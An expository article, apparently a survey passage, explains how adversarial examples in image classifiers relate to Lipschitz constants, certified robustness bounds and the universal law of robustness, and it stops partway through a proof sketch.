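# Adversarial vulnerability, Lipschitz constants and the case for large overparametrization

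## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and interpolation

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. One explanation is that trained neural networks compute functions that are too steep, so a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant. A related body of theory concerns whether a network can fit its training data without becoming steep, and how large it has to be to do so.

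### Classifiers, scores and the size of a perturbation

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the subject with a standard test case, CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The letter d stands for this input dimension.

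A neural network classifier computes a score for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign gives the answer. Scores normally vary continuously with the input, while the answer stays constant over regions of the input space and changes at decision boundaries, where the two highest scores tie. An adversarial example is close to an ordinary input but on the other side of such a boundary.

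The size of a perturbation depends on the measure of distance. Write δ for the perturbation, a list of d changes, one for each input number. Its Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and its maximum norm is the largest single change, ignoring signs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a practical reason for using the maximum norm. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, and the file discards anything finer. A classifier should therefore not respond to a perturbation if each change in it is too small for the camera or file format to record.

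The two norms can give very different impressions of the same perturbation. Experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly allow each colour value to move by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range. If all 3,072 values move by that amount, the Euclidean length is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

Under the same Euclidean limit, an attacker could instead move three colour values from 0 to 1, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73, and leave the rest of the picture alone. In general, a maximum-norm limit of ε permits a Euclidean length of up to ε√d, which grows with the size of the image. For a photograph with 200,000 input numbers, changing each number by one level gives a length of about 1.75. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

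### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a function of one variable is the largest steepness of any straight line joining two points on its graph, whether the line rises or falls (strictly, the smallest number that no such line's steepness exceeds). It is 1 for sin x and 50 for sin 50x, which makes the same swings fifty times as fast. A function with a sudden jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the definition suits a network's scores and not its final answer, which can jump from one class to another.

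With many input dimensions the definition is the same, except that distance replaces the difference between two numbers:

L = the supremum of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs x and x′.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a differentiable score on a convex region (one without gaps or dents), the Lipschitz constant L equals the greatest length of the gradient anywhere in that region. The constant is therefore a worst case over the whole input space. A function can be nearly flat around every photograph in a collection and still have a very large L because it changes steeply somewhere no photograph lies. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of score change to input distance among inputs near a given point, and it can be far smaller.

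By the definition of the Lipschitz constant L, an adversarial perturbation of length r changes the score by at most L × r. If a two-class score is 2 at some input and L is 1, no perturbation shorter than 2 can reverse the sign. Robustness certificates use this reasoning. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, start from the idea of tolerance, the largest perturbation that leaves the answer unchanged. A large L does not prove that a network is vulnerable, because it means only that the score changes steeply between some pair of inputs, which may be far from any real image or decision boundary.

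The simplest layer of a neural network is a linear one, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels in the difference between two outputs, so inputs that differ by δ produce outputs that differ by Wδ. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is called the spectral norm of W and equals its largest singular value. For example, if W multiplies the first of two coordinates by 3 and the second by 0.5, it turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches 3 units from the centre in one direction and 0.5 units in the other, so its spectral norm is 3.

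Between linear layers, a network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants, so the product of the linear layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. This bound can be loose. Suppose the layer just described feeds into a second one that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 3. The product of the norms is 9. But if all the numbers are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, the two layers together multiply each coordinate by only 1.5, because each layer shrinks the coordinate that the other stretches.

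### How the Lipschitz explanation began

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and the idea of tracing such examples to steep layers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and looked for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel value in the permitted range. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error with respect to the wrong label.

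The search succeeded on every network the researchers tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a set of slightly altered photographs, including one of a school bus, as "ostrich". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, yet accuracy was still 51 per cent. So the direction of an adversarial perturbation matters far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

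In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues used the spectral norm of each layer's weights in AlexNet to compute an upper bound on that layer's Lipschitz constant. The bounds for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Even if all eight were 2.75, their product would exceed 3,000, so the bounds allow a tiny change in the image to cause a large change in the scores. This calculation is the origin of the Lipschitz explanation. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out. They suggested penalising large layer bounds during training as a remedy.

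A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear score in many dimensions is already vulnerable, so explaining adversarial examples doesn't require assuming anything unusual about deep networks. Let the score be w·x, the sum of the inputs x weighted by w. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, each input adds about 0.0003 to the score, for a total of 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical total would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

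Goodfellow and colleagues offered this account as an alternative to earlier guesses about extreme nonlinearity. It is compatible with an account in terms of Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a linear score is the length of w, here about 0.554, and multiplying it by the perturbation's Euclidean length of 1.74 gives the same 0.96. The function has the same moderate slope everywhere, but the perturbation is large in Euclidean length even though it looks negligible in each pixel.

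### Interpolation, noise and the number of parameters

One possible reason training would produce a steep function is that the network has to match many training labels. Let the training data be n pairs (x_i, y_i) of inputs and labels. A function f interpolates the data if f(x_i) = y_i for every i.

Labels usually contain noise, because people mislabel photographs and some photographs are ambiguous. The noise level, σ², is the average variance of the label given the input, and no predictor can have an expected squared error below it. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and a random 5 per cent of them have the wrong sign. For an input whose proper label is +1, the average label is 0.9 and the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Predicting 0.9 gives the lowest possible expected squared error on new data, which is 0.19. A network that interpolates has a training error of zero, so it has fitted the wrong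 labels too. Fitting below the noise level is a weaker condition, which requires a training error of at most σ² − ε for some positive ε, but it still involves fitting part of the noise.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how readily networks do this. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class, which left no pattern to learn, and trained standard networks without changing their settings. A version of the Inception architecture matched the random labels on 100 per cent of the training images and scored 9.78 per cent on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100 per cent in training, but its test accuracy was between roughly 86 and 89 per cent, depending on which training aids they used.

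How large must a network be to interpolate? The theory often starts from the two-layer network, which Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, write as

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mψ(w_m·x + b_m).

Each term is a hidden neuron. It forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a number b, applies a nonlinear function ψ such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a. The width m is the number of hidden neurons. Each neuron has d weights plus the two numbers a and b, so the parameter count p is m(d + 2), or roughly md.

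Interpolating n data points imposes n equations. Classically, n parameters are enough, because n equations generically need only n unknowns, as Bubeck and Sellke (2021) note in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. For example, a straight line has two parameters and can pass through two points, and a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through n points with distinct inputs. The count is similar for neural networks on randomly placed data, where Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj cite earlier results that about n/d neurons, and so about n parameters, suffice.

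Zhang and colleagues construct a network with 2n + d parameters that fits any n labels. Its n neurons share one direction in the input space (d numbers), which puts the training points in order. Each neuron has its own threshold, placed so that the neuron outputs zero for every point before its own. One can then set the n output weights in sequence, each fitting one more point without changing the fit at earlier ones. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a single numerical label per image, that makes 103,072 parameters. The construction does nothing to keep the function flat. With 50,000 points along one direction, neighbours with different labels may be very close together, and the function has to change from one label to the other within that gap.

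The count is a rule of thumb that does not hold for every family of functions. The curves sin αx have a single parameter, but Sterkenburg and colleagues recall that for any n there are n points on which every pattern of signs can be produced by some choice of α. The curves do this by oscillating fast, and the Lipschitz constant of sin αx is |α|. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) warns that comparing the number of parameters with the number of data points gives only a rough guide to whether a model is overparametrized.

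Subject to that caution, overparametrization means having more parameters than training points. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 for each training image. Even counting ten equations per image, one for each class score, gives only 500,000 equations. In experiments described by Sterkenburg and colleagues, test error first falls as models grow, then rises towards the size at which interpolation becomes possible. Beyond that size it often falls again, although classical statistics would lead one to expect such flexible models to fit the noise and predict badly. Engineers therefore have little reason to stop at the classical count. This explains why they tolerate very large networks, but it doesn't establish that the extra parameters are necessary for anything.

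Models might need their extra parameters to be robust. An interpolation is smooth here if its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the number of data points n and their dimension d grow. Husain and Balle ask how small the Lipschitz constant can be for a model of a given class that fits the data. The best-known answer is the law of robustness, a lower bound that *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) restates as being of order √(nd/p), where p is the number of parameters. The two questions at issue are whether large Lipschitz constants explain why trained classifiers are so fragile, and whether a model must be very large to fit noisy data smoothly.

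## How far the Lipschitz constant explains adversarial examples

The law of robustness is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, so it is relevant to adversarial examples only to the extent that L is. That extent depends on how widely the classifier's scores are separated and on where the function is steep.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Write F(x) for the list of class scores at an input x, and suppose that the list as a whole has Lipschitz constant L, so that ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every perturbation δ. The margin g is the amount by which the top score exceeds the runner-up. To change the answer, an attacker has to close this gap by lowering the top score, raising a rival's score, or both. The smallest change in the list that does so, measured by Euclidean length, lowers the one by g/2 and raises the other by g/2. Its length is √(g²/4 + g²/4) = g/√2. A perturbation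 of length r moves the list by at most Lr, so a successful attack needs Lr ≥ g/√2. No perturbation shorter than

g / (√2 L)

can therefore change the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the bound in this form and used it to compute a guaranteed safe distance for each image.

With a margin of 2 and L = 20, the safe distance is 2/(1.414 × 20), or about 0.07. This is very small, since changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one level out of 256 gives a perturbation of length 0.22. At the same margin, a guarantee against every perturbation of up to 8/255 per value, whose length can reach 1.74, would require L to be at most about 0.81.

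The factor √2 comes from bounding all the scores together. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead give each class its own constant. If the top class has constant K₁ and a rival has K₂, the gap between their scores shrinks by at most K₁ + K₂ per unit of distance, so the safe distance with respect to that rival is the gap divided by K₁ + K₂. They get a longer safe distance by bounding the difference between the two scores directly. The sum K₁ + K₂ allows for the scores moving in opposite directions, but brightening a photograph, for example, might raise both by the same amount and leave the difference unchanged.

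Such a guarantee holds only if the number used for L is a true upper bound. The fast estimate that Leino and colleagues use during training does not always meet this condition. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) therefore recomputes the bounds after training with a program written in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check a proof that the program is correct.

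The same inequality also gives a lower bound on L. If a perturbation of length r changes the answer at an input with margin g, then L is at least g/(√2 r). For example, a network that has a margin of 2 at some photograph and changes its answer after a perturbation of length 0.05 must have an L of at least 28. More generally, if two inputs at distance r have score lists at distance D, then L is at least D/r. These bounds need no assumption about the network or the data. An adversarial example is therefore evidence that the function is steep relative to the margin, but the function may still be quite flat if the scores were almost tied. At an input with a margin of only 0.01, a function with L = 1 could change its answer after a perturbation of length about 0.007.

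### Why a large constant proves little

A large L need not indicate vulnerability, partly because L is the score's steepest slope anywhere. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) illustrates this with two training points of different classes and a score that jumps halfway between them. If the points are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the score is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above it, the score has no finite Lipschitz constant. Yet an attacker has to move either point by 0.5 to change its label, and no classifier can do better for both points.

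If a steep ramp replaces the jump, rising from −1 at 0.495 to +1 at 0.505, the Lipschitz constant L becomes 2/0.01 = 200. When the sign of a single score gives the answer, the safe distance is the size of the score divided by L, here 1/200 = 0.005, which is a hundredth of the true distance.

The other reason is that the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies L by 10, but the top score at every input stays the same, so the decision boundaries and adversarial examples don't change. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) conclude that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with constant 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. In the example with g = 2 and L = 20, the division reduces the margin to 0.1 and the constant to 1, and the safe distance is still 0.07.

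Ordinary training does inflate the scale. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for two classes and a label y of ±1 is log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). For a correctly classified example with a score of 2, the loss is about 0.127. Doubling the score lowers the loss to about 0.018 without changing the predicted class, and no finite score brings it to zero. Béthune and colleagues prove that a network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity if training drives its cross-entropy towards zero on data with at least two different labels. When they trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out digits stayed at about 99 per cent.

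Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small network with cross-entropy and found that its largest gradient on the training data increased 63-fold. The scale of the outputs does not fully explain this growth, since networks trained on squared error also became much steeper, even though squared error penalises outputs that overshoot their targets.

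In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) conclude from the rescaling argument that the Lipschitz constant L of the scores is uninformative about a classifier, and they use class stability and a margin normalised by L instead. This objection applies less to the original law of robustness, because that law concerns functions that must come close to given numerical labels. If a function fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly, dividing its outputs to shrink L would break the fit. The safe distance at every training point is then at least 1/L.

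Dividing the margin by L removes the dependence on scale, but the result still depends on the steepest place, as the ramp shows. A local constant ignores steep places far from the input, but it grows with the scores. The most informative quantity is therefore the margin divided by a local constant. For a guarantee at radius r, the local constant must cover every point within r of the input. The gradient at the input alone is not enough, since on the ramp it is zero at 0.49, only 0.01 from the decision boundary.

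Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant can, in principle, give the same guarantees as local constants, which need a new calculation for every input. Suppose a two-class network's local constants guarantee its answers within a distance ε of each point in some finite set. Points with different answers must then lie more than 2ε apart. One can divide the input space into cells, each containing the places nearest to one of the points, and use the walls between differently labelled cells as a new decision boundary. A score that rises at a steady rate with distance from this boundary has the same slope everywhere, and its global constant guarantees all the same answers. In the ramp example, the straight line 2x − 1 is such a score. It takes the values −1 and +1 at the two points and its constant is 2, which gives a safe distance of 0.5, exactly the true distance.

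So the gap between global and local constants is a property of a particular network, and a different network could have no such gap on the same data. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a network. Their method adds an extra output that gets the highest score whenever the global bound is too weak to guarantee the answer, so ordinary training penalises unnecessary steepness. On MNIST, this gave a certified accuracy of 63 per cent for perturbations of length up to 1.58.

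### Bounding and estimating the constant

Khromov and Singh cite a proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing L exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for all networks. For ReLU networks, the difficulty is the number of cases to check. Such a network is linear within any region of inputs that activate the same neurons, so L is the greatest steepness among these regions. With 500 hidden neurons, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) conceivable activation patterns. Many never occur, but finding out which ones do is part of computing L.

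Szegedy and colleagues introduced the upper bound that takes the least compute, the product of the layers' spectral norms. It extends to other common components, such as residual layers. A residual layer adds its input to the output of an inner function, so its constant is at most C + 1 if the inner function has constant C. The attention layers of transformers have no finite constant over unrestricted inputs, as Khromov and Singh note, so the product gives no bound for a standard vision transformer.

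Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that the product of the layer norms can overestimate a function's Lipschitz constant however the network's weights are chosen. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but a ReLU network that computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product of 2, and no other choice of weights gives a smaller one. More generally, for norms based on the largest single change, they proved a limit on every ReLU network whose product is at most k. Along any line through the input space, scaled to unit speed in that norm, the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends add up to at most 2k.

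For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end. These add up to 4, so k must be at least 2. For a zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine turning points, the slope changes add up to 18 and the two ends add 2. The total is 20, so k must be at least 10, although the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. A penalty on the product therefore discourages a network from bending, even where bending would not make it steeper.

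Huster and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this diagnosis. They trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised the product of the norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the guaranteed region around the digits, but a stronger one reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the guarantees. The same happened on the training digits, which suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data well rather than overfitted.

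Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that computers can solve efficiently, gives a tighter bound for two-layer networks. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is linear and its steepness is easy to calculate. The method treats every combination of active neurons as possible and solves a relaxed version of the search for the steepest one. For the absolute value, activating both neurons gives a slope of 1 − 1 = 0 and activating one gives a slope of size 1, so the steepest pattern gives the correct value, 1.

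The method can still give too large a bound because it counts activation patterns that no input can produce. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 on either side. The method gives a bound of 2, the slope if both neurons were active together, even though one is active only when x > 1 and the other only when x < −1. Huster and colleagues show that this bound can also be arbitrarily loose for functions with many oscillations.

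L is simpler to estimate from below, by computing the gradient at many inputs and taking the greatest length. With several scores the gradient is a matrix, and its spectral norm replaces the length. L is at least this value but may be larger, so a sampled gradient cannot support a guarantee. Even sampling takes a lot of computation on large data sets. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and Khromov and Singh calculate that evaluating all the gradients of a network once takes almost as much computation as training it. They used 200,000 photographs instead. In a test on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, samples of that size gave a value about 10.5 per cent lower than the full training set did.

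### The distance between the bounds in trained networks

For ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, Khromov and Singh found that the two estimates were about 40 orders of magnitude apart after training on ImageNet. The product of layer norms was already on the order of 10²⁷ before training. The product has one factor per layer, so any looseness multiplies with depth. A number this large gives no useful guarantee and is hardly evidence that the network is steep.

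The researchers could check where the true Lipschitz constant lies in one small case. They generated 45 points in the plane from three overlapping classes and trained a network with two hidden layers until it classified all of them correctly. The largest gradient at the training points was 135.8, and the product of the norms was 389.1. The largest gradient on a grid of a million points over the whole region was 144.2, only 6 per cent above the value from the training points. The function was steepest near its decision boundaries, and the training points were close to those boundaries, so their largest gradient was close to the maximum.

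Searching a grid of inputs is infeasible for photographs with 150,528 input numbers, so Khromov and Singh searched where large gradients seemed likely. They took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the largest gradients in ResNet18 and averaged them in pairs. The gradients at these blended images were larger overall, but by less than a factor of two. For six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they added adversarial perturbations of length up to 0.5 to the training images, and the largest gradient rose or fell by at most 6 per cent.

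This is good evidence that the sampled value describes the network's behaviour near its data. It's much weaker evidence about the global constant, because a million points are a negligible sample of a space with 150,528 dimensions and could easily miss steep regions far from any photograph. Adversarial examples depend on the behaviour near the data, but the difference between the sampled value and the global constant could matter for a theorem that bounds the global constant from below.

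Tsuzuku and colleagues had earlier measured how loose each step of the argument is, from the computed bound to the actual attack. For a network trained without special precautions, they compared the safe distance with the smallest adversarial perturbation that DeepFool, a standard attack, could find. The computed upper bound on L was 39.9 times their estimate of the global constant, which was 1.13 times the typical local constant. The perturbations DeepFool found were 1.82 times as long as the local constant implied. These factors multiply to about 82, mostly because the computed bound is loose.

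The split is approximate because both constants were estimated from sampled gradients, and a different attack might have found shorter perturbations. The last factor is still the most direct support here for the Lipschitz explanation, because in that network the margin divided by the local constant predicted the length of a successful attack to within a factor of about two.

### Whether the data force a classifier to be steep

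Trained networks might be steep because accurate classification requires it. If images of cats and dogs lay very close together, any accurate classifier would have to change its answer over a tiny distance. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this by finding, for every image in four data sets, the nearest image with a different label. They measured distances in the maximum norm, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. The data sets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

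| Data set | Closest pair of training images with different labels | Closest test image and differently labelled training image | Standard perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An attacker who can alter two differently labelled images can make them identical only if they are at most twice the standard perturbation apart. For CIFAR-10 that limit is 0.062, and the closest pair is more than three times as far apart. These figures exclude a handful of faulty examples, such as identical SVHN images with different labels. Those examples make perfect accuracy impossible, but they are far too rare to explain why ordinary networks fail on most of their test images.

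Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that images of two classes are always at least 2r apart, and let

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / (2r).

Moving x by a distance s changes each of the two distances by at most s, so f changes by at most s/r, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. At a positive image, the distance to the nearest positive image is zero and the distance to the nearest negative image is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. By the same argument, f is at most −1 at a negative image, so no perturbation of these images shorter than r can change the sign of f. For cats against all other classes in the CIFAR-10 training set, r is at least 0.106, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of about 9.4 in this norm classifies every image correctly and withstands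 perturbations three times the standard size.

The result is similar for Euclidean distance. Huster and colleagues report that 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A construction much like the one above gives a classifier with scores of ±1 and a Lipschitz constant of 2/4.58, or 0.44, that is safe at those images up to a distance of 2.29. This is more than 1.74, the largest Euclidean distance allowed by the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

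Béthune and colleagues show that limiting the Lipschitz constant need not reduce accuracy, even when the classes are not separated. For almost any boundary between two classes, a classifier can score each point by its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and reproduces every decision. Its absolute value is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so it gives the largest robustness guarantee possible for that boundary. They also prove that a neural network with constant 1 can classify without error if the classes are separated by some positive distance. To demonstrate this, they trained such a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with random labels, and it reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on the training images.

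Béthune and colleagues present this as a correction to Huster and colleagues, who wrote that Lipschitz-based approaches suffer from representational limitations. The two sets of results are compatible, because Huster and colleagues proved their limit for ReLU networks whose layer norms have a small product, while Béthune and colleagues use a different nonlinear function, which sorts the numbers in a layer in pairs. Such a network can turn x into the pair (x, −x), sort it, and keep the larger number, which is |x|. Every step has a norm of 1 if the size of a change is measured by its largest coordinate, so the product is 1 instead of 2.

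The random-label experiment shows that a constant of 1 does not by itself make a network robust, because the network can still have tiny margins. The result of training under this constraint depends on the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor τ, called the temperature, before computing the cross-entropy. With a high τ, small margins are enough to bring the loss near its minimum, and the network fits more of the training data. With a low τ, the loss favours larger margins, even if the network makes some errors. On CIFAR-10, a small network with constant 1 reached 88.2 per cent accuracy once they had tuned the loss, and adjusting τ traded accuracy against robustness. They argue that the usual setting, τ = 1, is partly why such networks are thought to be inaccurate.

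Networks without these constraints do not come close to the functions in the proofs. Yang and colleagues measured local constants by searching around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaging over the images. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the average was 426 and the network classified no test image correctly under attack. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images, lowered the average to 26 and raised accuracy under attack to 43.5 per cent. TRADES, which penalises changes in the output under perturbation, gave an average of 13 and an accuracy under attack of 48.6 per cent at its strongest setting. Both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.8 per cent to about 84 per cent.

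Across these methods, networks with a smaller local Lipschitz constant are mostly more robust, but the constant doesn't fully explain robustness. A method that penalises gradients had a constant of 28.5 and a robust accuracy of 21.3 per cent, while TRADES at its weakest setting had almost the same constant, 28.0, and a robust accuracy of 43.7 per cent. On Restricted ImageNet, the weak version of TRADES had more than twice the constant of the gradient penalty and was still more robust. Differences in margin are the natural explanation, since a network that separates its scores more widely is safer than another with the same constant.

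Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods, not the data. They point to overfitting. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached a robust accuracy of about 93 per cent on the training images, some 50 points higher than on the test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised robust test accuracy for the strongest TRADES setting from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent and made the network flatter.

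The existence proof supports only part of that conclusion. Computing f requires the distance from an input to every possible image of a class, but a training set contains only a sample of those images. A test image may be 0.22 away from the nearest training image of another class and further from the nearest one of its own, and a version of f built from the training set would then misclassify it. Huster and colleagues say their own construction would probably generalise poorly.

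Being able to learn an accurate classifier also doesn't guarantee being able to learn a robust one, even when both exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a theorem called "No Free Robustness", which describes a family of data distributions that each have a classifier with 100 per cent robust accuracy. In every distribution, the sign of a single coordinate gives the label, so a learning algorithm can easily find a linear classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The algorithm may still not be able to find the robust classifier from the same data.

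## The universal law of robustness and its proof

The flat, robust classifiers that Yang and colleagues and Huster and colleagues constructed compare each input with stored images. For the CIFAR-10 training set, they must store 50,000 × 3,072 numbers, or about 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke proved that storage of this order is unavoidable when the labels are noisy and the inputs vary in all d dimensions. Under their law of robustness, which covers almost any family of functions with p parameters, a function can fit n training examples below the noise level only by being steep if p is far below nd.

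### The theorem

The training data are n independent pairs (x_i, y_i) from one distribution, with inputs in d dimensions and labels between −1 and 1. The model is a family of functions with p real parameters. No parameter may exceed some fixed power of n and d, and a small change in the parameters must produce at most a proportionally small change in the output for any input. The limit on parameter size excludes families such as the curves sin αx with unlimited α.

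The law assumes that the inputs come from an isoperimetric distribution or a mixture of such distributions. On an isoperimetric distribution, every function with a moderate Lipschitz constant is nearly constant. The law also assumes that the noise level σ² is positive, because without noise the labels might follow a simple, smooth rule that a small model could represent exactly.

Under these assumptions, with high probability over the draw of the data, every function in the family with a training error of at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant L of at least the order of

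(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The conference version of the paper has ε in place of ε/σ. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, quote the form with ε/σ from the later journal version. It gives a higher floor, since σ is at most 1.

Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, so σ = 1, and the model interpolates them, so ε = 1. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, nd is 1,000,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound on L is √(1,000,000/10,000) = 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters, 5 for one with 40,000 and 1 for one with 1,000,000. If the labels instead follow a rule and only 5 per cent have the wrong sign, σ is about 0.44 and an interpolating model has ε = σ² = 0.19, which multiplies each bound by about 0.44.

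These values apply to inputs of length about 1. In high dimensions, random inputs of that length lie about 1.4 apart, so a function that goes from −1 to +1 between two of them already needs an L of about 1.4. A lower bound of 1 on L therefore adds no restriction, and the law stops having any effect at a model size of roughly nd.

The theorem shows that a large model is necessary for smooth interpolation, but not that it is sufficient. A family with 1,000,000 parameters may contain one interpolating function with L = 2 and another with L = 2,000, and the theorem does not determine which one training will find. If the model is too small, no training method can find a smooth interpolating function, because the bound holds for every function in the family at once. A small model can stay smooth only by leaving the noise unfitted, for instance if training is stopped early.

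### Isoperimetry

A distribution of d-dimensional inputs satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where E f is the average of f over the distribution. The values of f therefore typically differ from their average by no more than the order of L√(c/d).

The standard example is a Gaussian distribution whose d coordinates each have variance 1/d, for which c = 1. A typical input has length 1, but that length is spread over so many directions that inputs barely differ along any one of them. The first coordinate, a function with L = 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Isoperimetry extends this from single coordinates to all Lipschitz functions. Uniform distributions on spheres and suitably scaled cubes also satisfy isoperimetry.

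For d = 100, the chance that a function with L = 1 is at least 1 away from its average is at most 2e^(−50), or about 4 × 10^(−22). For a function with L = 10, the same formula gives 1.2, which is no constraint on a probability. Isoperimetry stops limiting such deviations once L reaches about √d, which is also the law's lower bound on L for a model with only n parameters.

A function that is nearly constant on almost all inputs can still take the values +1 and −1 at the training points, since it can have a narrow bump at each of them. But one can only pick such a function after seeing the data, because the bumps have to be at the training points. The proof determines how many functions a family must contain before one of them is likely to have its bumps in the right places.

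### The argument for an exact fit

Amin Karbasi of Yale University calls the proof "very elementary" in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*. Its core takes a few lines if the labels are coin flips and the model fits them exactly.

Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before any data is drawn. If the average of f is negative, it is at least 1 away from the label +1, and otherwise it is at least 1 away from −1. So f must deviate from its average by at least 1 to match one of the two labels, and by isoperimetry an input with that label satisfies f(x) = y with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n training points have that label. Since the points are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the probability that f fits all n points is at most roughly exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.

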